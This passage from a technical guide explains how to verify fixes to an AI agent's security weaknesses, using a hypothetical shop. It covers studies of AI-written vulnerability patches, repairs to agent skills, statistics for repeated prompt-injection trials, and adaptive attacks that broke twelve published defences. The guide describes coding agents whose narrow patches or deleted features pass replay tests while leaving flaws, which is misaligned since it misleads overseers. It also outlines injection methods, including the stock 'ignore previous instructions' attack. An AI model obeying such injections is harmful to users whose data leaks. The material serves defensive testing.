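|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

The replay test overstated the agents' success by a factor of 1.83 on average and ranked some of them in the wrong order. For example, GPT-5 blocked far more of the original attacks than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

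The failures resemble the bad repairs for finding A. Codex produced 81 patches that passed the replay but failed a stronger check. In 41 of them, it had added a narrow check near where the program crashed. For example, a patch to mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language, guarded only one of several routines that read a function's arguments, so the others could still crash. Another agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, by deleting a block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections. A positive control that used the deleted feature would have exposed this.

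Shen and colleagues selected vulnerabilities that should be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes. Narrow patches are more likely to fail on these, so the factor of 1.83 probably overstates the problem for ordinary flaws. But their strongest checks still missed some bad patches. When they reviewed accepted patches by hand, about 7% of those from Codex and from Atlantis, a specialised system, had only partly fixed the underlying flaw.

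A working team also has no trusted patch to compare its fix with, so the researchers suggest comparing the old version with the new one. The shop could save the file tool's output for a few hundred ordinary requests, repeat the requests after the repair and have somebody examine each difference. Some differences will be intended, since a repair is meant to change what the program does.

In an October study, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. For each bug, they had the original attack, the project's existing tests and the tests its developers added with the official fix. They replayed each attack ten times because some flaws depend on timing and don't appear on every run.

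Claude Opus 4.7's patches blocked 90.2% of the attacks but passed only 60.7% of the developers' new tests. Of the 101 patches that blocked the attack, 33 (32.7%) failed the developers' tests. Patches from an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, blocked 77.7% of attacks, and 43.7% of the patches that did so failed the developers' tests. The projects' existing tests were little help in telling good patches from bad, since about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

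A patch that fails a developer's test may still have removed the vulnerability. In the study's example, `range()`, a function in the programming language PHP, crashed when it received a number and an empty list. One possible patch rejects any mixture of numbers and other types. It stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The 32.7% therefore includes patches that broke something useful as well as patches that left the program open to attack. The developers' tests can also be too narrow. Small differences between models may be due to chance because the researchers ran each model only once.

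The study also shows why a test needs an "inconclusive" verdict. Some agents wrote good repairs and then added their own tests to a file that the official tests also changed. The edits conflicted, so the official tests could not run, and the scoring program marked the repairs as failures. Such problems affected up to about 32% of cases in a single run. Le and colleagues recommend reporting them as errors in the test process.

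A patch that passes several tests may still fail against an attacker who can study it. *P2Patch* (2026) treats each accepted patch as a new target for an attacking program. In its experiments on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking program got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs. Adding each successful bypass to the requirements for the next patch raised the score on a separate set of security tests from 0.781 to 0.847. The shop can do the same by hand, by asking a colleague to look for a way around the check in the repaired file tool and adding any bypass they find to the table of tests.

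### How many published fixes involve AI

AI agents now contribute to a noticeable share of public security fixes. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the code changes cited in GitHub-reviewed security advisories for signs of a coding agent, such as a message crediting Claude or Copilot as co-author. They found signs for 469 advisories. In 448 of these, the change credited an AI tool or came from an agent's account. The evidence for the other 21 was weaker, because the change only added instructions or settings for an agent.

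The 469 advisories made up 0.05% of all advisories published in 2024, 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. From July to September 2026, the monthly share ranged from 6.4% to 9.9%. Flaws like finding A, which let a program reach files outside its folder, made up 10.7% of the AI-associated advisories and 7.4% of a comparable group.

These shares could be too low, because programmers don't always credit an AI tool and the credit can disappear when a project combines several changes into one. They could also be too high, because an advisory may cite a test or a copy of the fix for an older release, and the researchers did not check which kind of change the AI had helped with. They also had to discard 29 advisories because "Devin" referred to a person, not the AI agent.

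The study did not measure whether the fixes worked, so it gives no reason to think that AI-written fixes are worse than others. But if a programmer at the shop uses a coding agent to repair finding A, the agent shouldn't also write the only test, because it could make the same wrong assumption in the fix and the test.

### Repairs to written skills

A skill usually combines scripts with instructions to the agent in ordinary English, so repairing a skill may mean deleting or rewriting a paragraph. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scans a skill, quotes the text behind each finding and proposes a repaired version.

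The researchers tested the scanner on skills containing planted hostile instructions, with a record of exactly what had been added. A program called the verifier compares the scanner's quotations with that record. If a quotation scores at least 0.8 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, the verifier counts the instruction as found. Otherwise, a separate language model determines whether it was found. The verifier also checks whether the repaired skill still contains the hostile behaviour.

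The verifier reads the skill without running it, so it can't show that the skill still works. Suppose somebody has added an instruction to the shop agent's refund skill to copy each order to an outside address. The repair deletes the whole paragraph, including an instruction to check the delivery date. The verifier would correctly report that the hostile instruction had gone, but the agent might now refund a kettle bought three years ago. To catch this, the shop has to run the repaired skill on one refund request the agent should grant and one it should refuse.

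The verifier also doesn't work for public skills, because there is no record of what, if anything, was added to them. For these skills, the researchers asked three people to review each repair. The reviewers judged 65 of 75 repairs effective. The other ten typically left part of the risk in place, relied on unenforceable instructions, or restricted the skill too much.

Mecca and colleagues then attacked five public skills before and after repair, using six different models:

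| Weakness in the skill | Models on which the attack worked before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gives access to a logged-in browser session | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Runs text from web pages as commands | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Runs code submitted by outside contributors | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Puts part of a request into a command without making it safe | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sends a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

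In total, successful attacks fell from 13 of 30 runs to 3. But the attack on the skill that put part of a request into a command never worked even before the repair, so its zero afterward isn't evidence that the repair worked. The researchers ran each combination of model and skill only once, so chance could explain some of the smaller changes.

The three remaining successes show how a written repair can fail even when its wording is right. The repaired browser skill told the agent to show the user a warning and wait for agreement, but one model did not comply. In the skill that sent out a login credential, the new prohibition was in a troubleshooting section. Two models went straight to the publishing step, and their records don't mention the prohibition.

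The shop should therefore put a new restriction in the part of the skill that the agent follows during normal work. If software can enforce the restriction, it belongs in the tool's code, where the model can't skip it.

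## Verifying a change in the model's behaviour with repeated trials

Even before any fix for finding B was tried, the agent ignored the tester's email in 88 of 100 attempts, so one ignored email after a fix is almost no evidence that the fix worked.

Ten failed attacks in a row are still weak evidence that a fix worked. An attack that works 5% of the time fails on a given attempt with probability 0.95, so a tester who stops after ten attempts has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of missing the weakness. This assumes that the attempts are *independent*, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next.

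### What a run of failed attacks shows

Suppose an attack fails in all n attempts. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the *95% upper bound*. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

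| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

To show with 95% confidence that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, the shop needs 299 attempts with no successes. An attack with a 1% success rate would fail 298 times in a row with probability 0.99²⁹⁸, which is just over 5%, and 299 times in a row with probability just under 5%.

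*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports bounds of this kind. It introduces AutoInject, a program that learns to write prompt injections, and compares it with stock attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. One stock attack, which tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions, had no successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With n = 144, the paper gives an upper bound of 2.60%, while the formula above gives 2.06%. The paper's bound is higher because it uses the Wilson interval, which is more cautious here. Either method is acceptable if the team chooses it before seeing the results.

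Each of the 144 trials was a different pairing of a banking task with an attack goal, rather than a repeat of the same pairing, so the 2.60% bound applies to the average over such pairings. If the attack failed in a pairing's only trial, its success rate for that pairing could still be as high as 95% by the same formula. The bound also covers only that attack; AutoInject's own injections succeeded 12.59% of the time against the same model.

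The denominator may be wrong too. Other stock attacks in the same column have rates of 3.37% and 5.69%, which no whole number of successes out of 144 would give. They match 32 and 54 successes out of 949, the size of the full benchmark. If the zero also came from 949 pairings, its upper bound would be 0.40%. The shop's own records avoid this doubt because they include the counts.

### What a low rate means over many attempts

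An attacker can send more than one email. If each has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

For this reason, some official and commercial evaluations now report success over repeated attempts. An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. CAISI staff gave an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet five malicious tasks, such as running a hostile script or emailing out a security code. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% when they tried each attack 25 times.

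Anthropic's system cards, which describe the testing of each model, include similar figures, several of them from tests by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for up to 100 attempts, and VentureBeat reports results for up to 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

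| Model tested | Success at one attempt | Measured success over repeated attempts | Prediction if every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
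| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The last column is calculated from the published single-attempt rates, and rounding makes its last two rows approximate. Every measured figure is below the calculated one, most likely because the single-attempt rate is an average over situations of unequal difficulty. If five of 100 agents always obey an attack and the other 95 never do, the success rate is 5% however often the attacker tries. If all 100 agents instead obeyed 5% of the time, 100 attempts on each would compromise nearly all of them.

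An average can overstate the danger to most agents and understate it for a few. CAISI found large differences between its five tasks and recommends examining each separately, partly because the tasks differ in the harm they cause. An attack that steals and deletes files may need attention even if it rarely works.

Reports also differ in what they count as an "attempt". Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models, measures how often a model is compromised within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the figures range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes these as 15 different attacks, which is a harder test than sending one attack 15 times.

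Other published figures cover only single attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates between 2.94% and 3.77% for injections hidden in material that the GPT-5.6 models read. According to the article, these percentages measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use. The shop can use such figures to choose a model, but it still has to measure finding B on its own agent.

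### When attempts are not independent

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026), a study of small open models, contains an extreme example of dependence. It tested programs that check a model's tool calls before they run. The strictest program allowed only the calls that the user's task required, but attacks on Qwen2.5-7B still got past it in 7.7% of 156 runs. All the successful attacks came from one of the 13 tasks, in which the attacker wanted a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write.

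Each task was run 12 times, so the attack must have worked in every run of one task and in no run of the other 12 tasks. If the runs had been independent, a 7.7% success rate per attempt would have given the attacker a 55% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The study's estimate was 8%.

Repeated attempts at one attack on one agent can be much closer to independent. In a separate measurement on the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aljumaily and colleagues estimated that an attacker using the most effective type of injection would succeed at least once in ten attempts 99.6% of the time if the attempts were independent. The estimate fell to 93.6% when they allowed for the dependence they observed when sending the same prompt again. The independent calculation is therefore a sensible first estimate of the chance that someone who keeps sending the shop the email from finding B will succeed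 at least once.

Dependence weakens the evidence from clean trials. Suppose the shop writes ten hostile emails and sends each one 30 times. If all 300 attempts fail, the shop can't treat them as 300 independent trials of "emails like these", because an email that fails once will probably fail again. A standard correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of repeats per email and ρ is the correlation between two attempts with the same email. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 300 attempts are worth about 77, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.8%. A clean run gives no way to estimate ρ, since every result is the same. The shop should report the number of different emails alongside the total.

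A published success rate of zero needs the same care. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of the automatic approval setting in Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials and the bound would be 4.1%. Both bounds apply only to scenarios like the 72 tested. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then devised a different attack, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample.

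The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Counting each scenario as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3%. A zero may also depend on safeguards outside the model. With those safeguards removed, Anthropic measured a success rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. A company that rents the model without the same safeguards can't assume the lower rate measured with them.

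A large set of working attacks can contain only a few distinct techniques. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a comparison of two automated attack tools. PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282, but both tended to reuse a trick once it worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Their built-in checks for variety measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

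The test setup can also make attempts dependent on each other. If the harness stores the model's first answer and returns it each time, 300 attempts amount to one. The same is nearly true if the shop sets the model to always choose its most likely next word. Each attempt should therefore start a new conversation, use the live agent's settings and make a fresh request to the model.

### Comparing the rates before and after a mitigation

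Suppose the shop tries a different hostile email 40 times before a mitigation and 40 times after. The attack succeeds 12 times before and 4 times after, so the measured success rate falls from 30% to 10%. Some or all of this drop could be due to chance.

A *confidence interval* gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. For x successes in n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is

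(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

This gives 18% to 45% before the mitigation and 4% to 23% after it. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether the rate fell, because the true rates would be equal only if the first were near the bottom of its range and the second near the top. Newcombe's method combines the two intervals into one for the difference, which gives a fall of between 2 and 37 percentage points.

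If the mitigation had done nothing, the 16 successes would have fallen at random among the 80 attempts. *Fisher's exact test* gives the probability, called the *p-value*, that they would then split at least as unevenly as 12 and 4. Here it is 4.8%. By the common convention that a p-value below 5% counts as evidence of a difference, this is evidence that the mitigation reduced the rate. The evidence is fragile, because one more success after the mitigation would have raised the p-value to 9.9%.

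A weakness is "reduced" if the attack's new success rate is lower than the old one by more than chance would explain. It is "closed" if the new rate is below a limit set in advance, which the shop has to check against the upper end of the second interval. Here the upper end is 23%, so the attack might still work almost one time in four, and the shop could call the weakness reduced but not closed. Even if all 40 later attempts had failed, the upper end would have been 7.2%.

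VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's safeguards for coding with Opus 4.8 lowered the success rate of single attack attempts from 7.03% to 2.09%. That is a useful reduction, but attacks still succeed about once in 48 attempts.

A mitigation can also seem to remove a weakness when the test was too small to tell. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to resist prompt injection and reported that complete attacks on WASP, a set of web-browsing tests, fell from 2.4% to 0%. They gave no confidence intervals. The percentages reported for WASP match whole numbers out of 84, so the fall was probably from two successful attacks to none. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 50%, and the upper bound on the new rate is 3.5%, which is higher than the old rate. The training did have an effect on AgentDojo, where successful attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. With hundreds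 of test cases, chance is very unlikely to explain such a large change.

The comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer has a similar problem. After the researchers trained one copy of a model on each tool's attacks, the most successful of three new attacks hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 11. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups tested, which makes the result more believable than these counts alone would.

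A mitigation may work even if a test finds no clear difference. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Aljumaily and colleagues counted 20 successes in 144 attempts without a defensive prompt and 18 in 144 with one, a p-value of 0.86. Newcombe's interval for the change in success rate runs from a rise of about 7 percentage points to a fall of about 9, so the prompt could have had a moderate effect in either direction. In a later test on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, a defensive prompt reduced the share of attacks the model obeyed from 86% to 55%.

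If the shop tries 40 different attacks once on each version, the right test is *McNemar's test* rather than Fisher's, because each attack provides a matched pair of results. McNemar's test uses only the attacks whose results changed. Suppose 12 attacks work on the old version and four on the new one. If eight attacks stopped working and none started, the exact p-value is 0.8%. If 12 stopped and four started, it is 7.7%. The shop therefore has to save the result for each attack, not just the totals.

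The shop needs more than 40 attempts to have a good chance of detecting a real improvement. If a mitigation lowers an attack's success rate from 12% to 4%, about 200 attempts on each version give an 80% chance of detecting the change. The shop should alternate between the two versions on the same day, so that an unannounced change by the model's provider affects both. It should also remeasure the old version's rate, because an attack often gets reported after doing unusually well in someone's first few tries, and it then tends to do worse even without a fix.

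### Correcting for a judge that misses successes

All these calculations assume that somebody has counted the successes correctly. For large tests, the counting usually falls to software or to a second language model acting as a judge. Suppose the judge detects a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failed attacks as successes. The true rate can then be estimated from the reported one:

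true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

If the judge marks 4 of 100 attacks as successful, detects 80% of real successes and raises no false alarms, the estimated true success rate is 0.04 / 0.8, or 5%. If it also marks 2% of failed attacks as successful, the estimate falls to 2.6%, and about half the reported successes are false. A person can remove the false alarms by reading the four reported cases. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the other 96 cases, which nobody has a reason to read.

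Successes that the judge misses also raise the upper bound on the success rate after a clean run. If the judge detects 80% of successes, 300 clean attempts give an upper bound of 1.25% instead of 1%, and it takes 373 clean attempts to bring the bound below 1%.

The share of successful attacks that a judge detects has to be measured on cases where the answer is known. General agreement with a human isn't enough, because if 3% of attacks succeed, a judge that always answers "failed" agrees with a careful human 97% of the time and detects nothing. The shop could send the tester's email to the unprotected agent about 500 times, which should produce around 60 real disclosures, and count how many the judge detects. The resulting share is uncertain. If the judge detects 40 of 50 disclosures, the measured share is 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%.

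Aljumaily and colleagues checked their automatic judge by having two authors label 200 runs by hand, in two samples of 100. Each author agreed with the judge on at least 96% of each sample. Successes were common in these tests, so high agreement is stronger evidence that the judge is accurate than it would be for a rare attack. The disagreements showed that the judge undercounted attempts that paraphrased the attacker's request or used an unexpected tool. For one kind of attack, it required the attacker's exact phrase. An earlier round of labelling had also led them to correct a rule that counted reading a secret file as obeying the attacker, even if the agent never sent the contents anywhere.

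With the smaller model, 13% of the attack runs couldn't be judged because their output was empty or unreadable, so the study treats its attack rates as lower bounds. The shop should repeat such runs, and if many still produce unusable output, it should find out why before drawing conclusions.

For finding B, the judge can be a program that searches the outgoing messages for random phrases. The tester puts a different phrase in each invented order. The program could miss a disclosure if the agent describes an order in its own words, and running it on the 60 or so known disclosures would show how often that happens.

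### Findings that come and go by chance

Suppose the shop builds a set of 200 different attacks, each of which works 2% of the time, and tries each one once before every release. On average, 200 × 0.02 = 4 attacks will succeed. Between one and eight will succeed in about 96% of runs, and none will succeed in fewer than 2% of runs.

The four successes will usually be different each time, because an attack that worked last week still has only a 2% chance of working this week. A tracker that closes findings automatically would log about four new findings and four fixes at every release. With weekly releases, it would log about 200 apparent fixes a year for an agent that hasn't changed, and somebody might spend time looking for the cause of each one.

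The total number of successful attacks is more informative than the list of which ones succeeded. Four successes in one run and five in the next are consistent with an unchanged agent, while 15 would deserve investigation. When a particular attack succeeds, the shop should repeat it, perhaps 100 times, to estimate its success rate. An attack that succeeds 2% of the time has a 13% chance of failing all 100 repeats, so even 100 failures aren't enough to dismiss it.

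Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. If the release gate compares the rates of 20 attacks with their previous rates and uses a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm can reach 64%. Holm's correction, which Aljumaily and colleagues used, makes the threshold stricter. The smallest of the 20 p-values has to be below 0.05 / 20, or 0.25%, for the gate to treat that change as real. The next smallest has to be below 0.05 / 19, and so on. The stricter thresholds mean the gate needs more attempts to detect a real change.

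### A closing condition for finding B

The owner has to decide what rate of successful attacks the shop can accept. A limit of 1% would give an attacker a 10% chance of succeeding at least once with ten emails and a 63% chance with 100. To keep the chance over 100 emails below 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.05%, and showing that would take about 5,800 attempts without a successful attack. At five cents each, these attempts would cost about $290. But they would establish the low rate only for the email tested, and an attacker can write a different one.

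The shop therefore accepts a 1% limit on the agent's behaviour and also restricts the order tool to the orders of the customer who wrote in. The full condition is:

| Part of the test | What the shop requires |
|---|---|
| The tester's original email | At most 2 successes in 700 attempts |
| 20 other emails with the same goal and route, including the invented refund dispute | 30 attempts each, and any email that succeeds even once must pass its own test of 700 |
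| Settings during these attempts | The live model, prompts and mail filter, with the new restriction on the order tool switched off |
| The restriction on the order tool | Switched on, it refuses direct requests for another customer's orders, by every known route |
| Detection of successes | The program recognises every one of at least 59 known disclosures |
| Failed or unreadable attempts | The shop repeats them, and the test is inconclusive if they exceed 5% of the total |
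| Positive control | The agent correctly answers at least 95 of 100 ordinary questions from customers |

Two successes in 700 attempts give an upper bound of 0.9% on the true success rate. If the program recognises all 59 known disclosures, it probably misses fewer than 5% of real ones, and the bound stays below 1% after allowing for those misses. The test allows two successes because allowing none would reject too many good mitigations. If the true rate were 0.2%, a mitigation would pass a test requiring no successes in 299 attempts only 55% of the time, but it would pass the 700-attempt test 83% of the time.

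The 20 other emails test whether different wordings work better than the original. An email that works 12% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts, but one that works 1% of the time has only a 26% chance. These tests don't support a claim about every possible email.

The order tool's restriction is off during the attacks because it would hide the model's behaviour. Aljumaily and colleagues measured the model's requests separately from the attacker's success. With their strictest program in place, Qwen2.5-7B requested the attacker's action in 84% of runs, but the attacker achieved the goal in 7.7%. If the shop recorded only the attacker's success, it wouldn't notice that the model had started requesting such actions more often, and a later mistake in the tool's code could let those requests through.

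Ordinary questions would expose a defence that, like PromptGuard, interferes with users' real tasks. In the study that compared PISmith and RL-Hammer, this detector discarded any document it flagged, and under one attack the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of those tasks.

The basic test needs 1,300 attack attempts, which would cost about $65 in model fees and take under three hours on ten copies of the agent. The shop must set the number of attempts beforehand and run them all, because a tester who stops when the results look good will pass too many bad mitigations. After a failed test, the shop should change the mitigation before testing again. If an attack's true success rate is 1%, the mitigation has up to a 5% chance of passing each test, so testing the same version ten times could give it a 40% chance of passing at least once.

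In the fourth scan, the original email succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts, which gives a confidence interval of 1.0% to 8.5%. If the true rate were 3%, the email would succeed about 21 times in 700 attempts, and the version would almost certainly fail the test. The shop would do better to improve the mail filter first, and finding B stays unresolved until a new version passes.

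## Testing a mitigation against attacks it was not built for

Suppose the shop improves its mail filter, and the next version meets the closing condition for finding B. The programmers could read all 21 test emails while they worked, so the filter may recognise those emails and little else. An attacker whose email fails will write a different one.

A stored set of attacks is still worth running on every release. If somebody loosens the filter by mistake, or a new model follows emailed instructions that the old one ignored, the set will probably reveal it the same day. But passing these tests is only weak evidence that the agent can resist an *adaptive* attacker, who studies each failure and changes the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried a standard attack from the AgentDojo benchmark on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and its success rate was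 0%. A program that rewrote its attack after each failure succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

Stored attacks also become less useful when the model changes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to attack nine others, then tried the attacks that worked on each one against the other eight. Many did not transfer. Attacks the shop collected on its old model may therefore miss weaknesses in the new one.

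### A test plan in three parts

The shop can test each mitigation in three ways:

| Part | Who prepares the attacks | What a success means | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Anyone, and the programmers may study them | A known failure has returned | The known failures have not returned |
| Held-back attacks | A tester who doesn't work on the mitigation | The mitigation fits the old attacks too closely | It also stops some attacks its builders never saw |
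| A search that responds to the mitigation | A program or person who sees each failure and tries again | An adaptive attacker can get through within the budget | This search failed within this budget |

The held-back attacks should use different techniques from the old ones, because a reworded copy of an old email tests almost the same thing. According to Wallace and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. The shop could similarly hold back every attack that arrives in a help article.

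The programmers should see only the totals for the held-back attacks. Once they have read one of these attacks, it should be grouped with the old attacks, and the tester has to write a replacement.

Before the search starts, the shop has to write down a budget that covers the number of tries, the model that rewrites the attacks, what the searcher knows about the mitigation, what the searcher sees after each try, and how many times the search restarts. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries. If the shop ran 200 tries on each of 20 customer requests, the 4,000 attempts would cost about $200, plus fees for the rewriting model, and take about eight hours on ten copies of the agent. The shop could run the search as part of the quarterly full scan.

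Any email that works then gets its own 700-attempt test to measure its success rate.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address *jailbreaks*, in which the user is the attacker and wants harmful content from the model.

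Every attack followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores what happens, selects the most promising tries and uses them to write the next ones. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- A search program had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier tries, up to 800 times per scenario.
- A second program used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model itself after each score. It had 32 sessions of five tries for each target.
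- A third used the defended model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The team used it only on RPO.
- More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The search ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. These are the results for seven defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of the stock attack | Scenarios broken by the search | Median tries to first success |
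|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
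| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The medians leave out scenarios where the search never found a successful attack. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

The remaining five defenses did no better. Attacks succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign, the retrained model whose developers had measured a 1.9% attack success rate on AgentDojo. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel.

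A defense can be much weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an injection. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke 76% of scenarios without any information about this design. When the researchers gave it the design, it found attacks that took effect only in the real run, and broke 95%. The shop should therefore tell its tester exactly how the mail filter works.

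People did better than the search program. In the 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one contestant broke each scenario, while the search broke 69% of them. The comparison is uneven because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best contestant to attempt all 29 broke 75%. So if the shop's automated search finds nothing, somebody should still spend an afternoon attacking by hand.

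### How far the result carries over

These attackers had advantages that a real attacker might not. The search against the filters received a confidence score after each try, whereas someone emailing the shop sees only the reply, if there is one. Hundreds of strange emails might also attract attention. But an attacker can practise on a private copy of a similar agent, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the typical successful search needed fewer than 50 tries against each defence.

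The defences may also have helped more than the paper concludes. It says the two prompt-based ones offered no improvement, but in its results for GPT-5 Mini, the search broke 75% of scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. The paper reports large variation between runs, so the difference could be partly chance. Repeating the test with several runs per scenario would settle the question.

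Other work agrees with the main finding. VeriGrey, the fuzzing tool, got past a defence that repeats the user's request far more often than a weaker program did. Aljumaily and colleagues cite one study in which adaptive attacks beat eight agent defences more than half the time, and another in which StruQ and a predecessor of Meta-SecAlign failed.

A later test of Meta-SecAlign found a much lower attack success rate. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a smaller version of Meta-SecAlign with two search programs that had around 250 tries per task. The better program hijacked the agent in 5 of 40 tasks, and in only 7 of 40 when the same model had no defence. The attacks came from a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the one Nasr's team used. An attacker that rarely succeeds against an undefended agent reveals little about a defence, so the shop should always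 run its search on the unprotected agent too.

### Counting techniques instead of attacks

The same paper compares PISmith and RL-Hammer, the two automated attack tools. The model retrained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one retrained on RL-Hammer's, although PISmith had found far more attacks (7,132 against 4,282).

He and colleagues collected the attacks on 560 practice tasks and tested the retrained models on a different benchmark, with three attacks that neither tool had supplied. They used two small models and two methods of retraining. *Reward training* lets the model act and rewards it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. *Imitation training* has it copy actions recorded when nobody was attacking. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks, out of 40, followed by the number of ordinary tasks completed,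 out of 97:

| Model and method | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 19 hijacked, 59 completed | 11, 53 | 8, 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 5, 52 | 6, 48 | 1, 57 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 11, 25 | 10, 29 | 4, 34 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 8, 16 | 6, 15 | 2, 29 |

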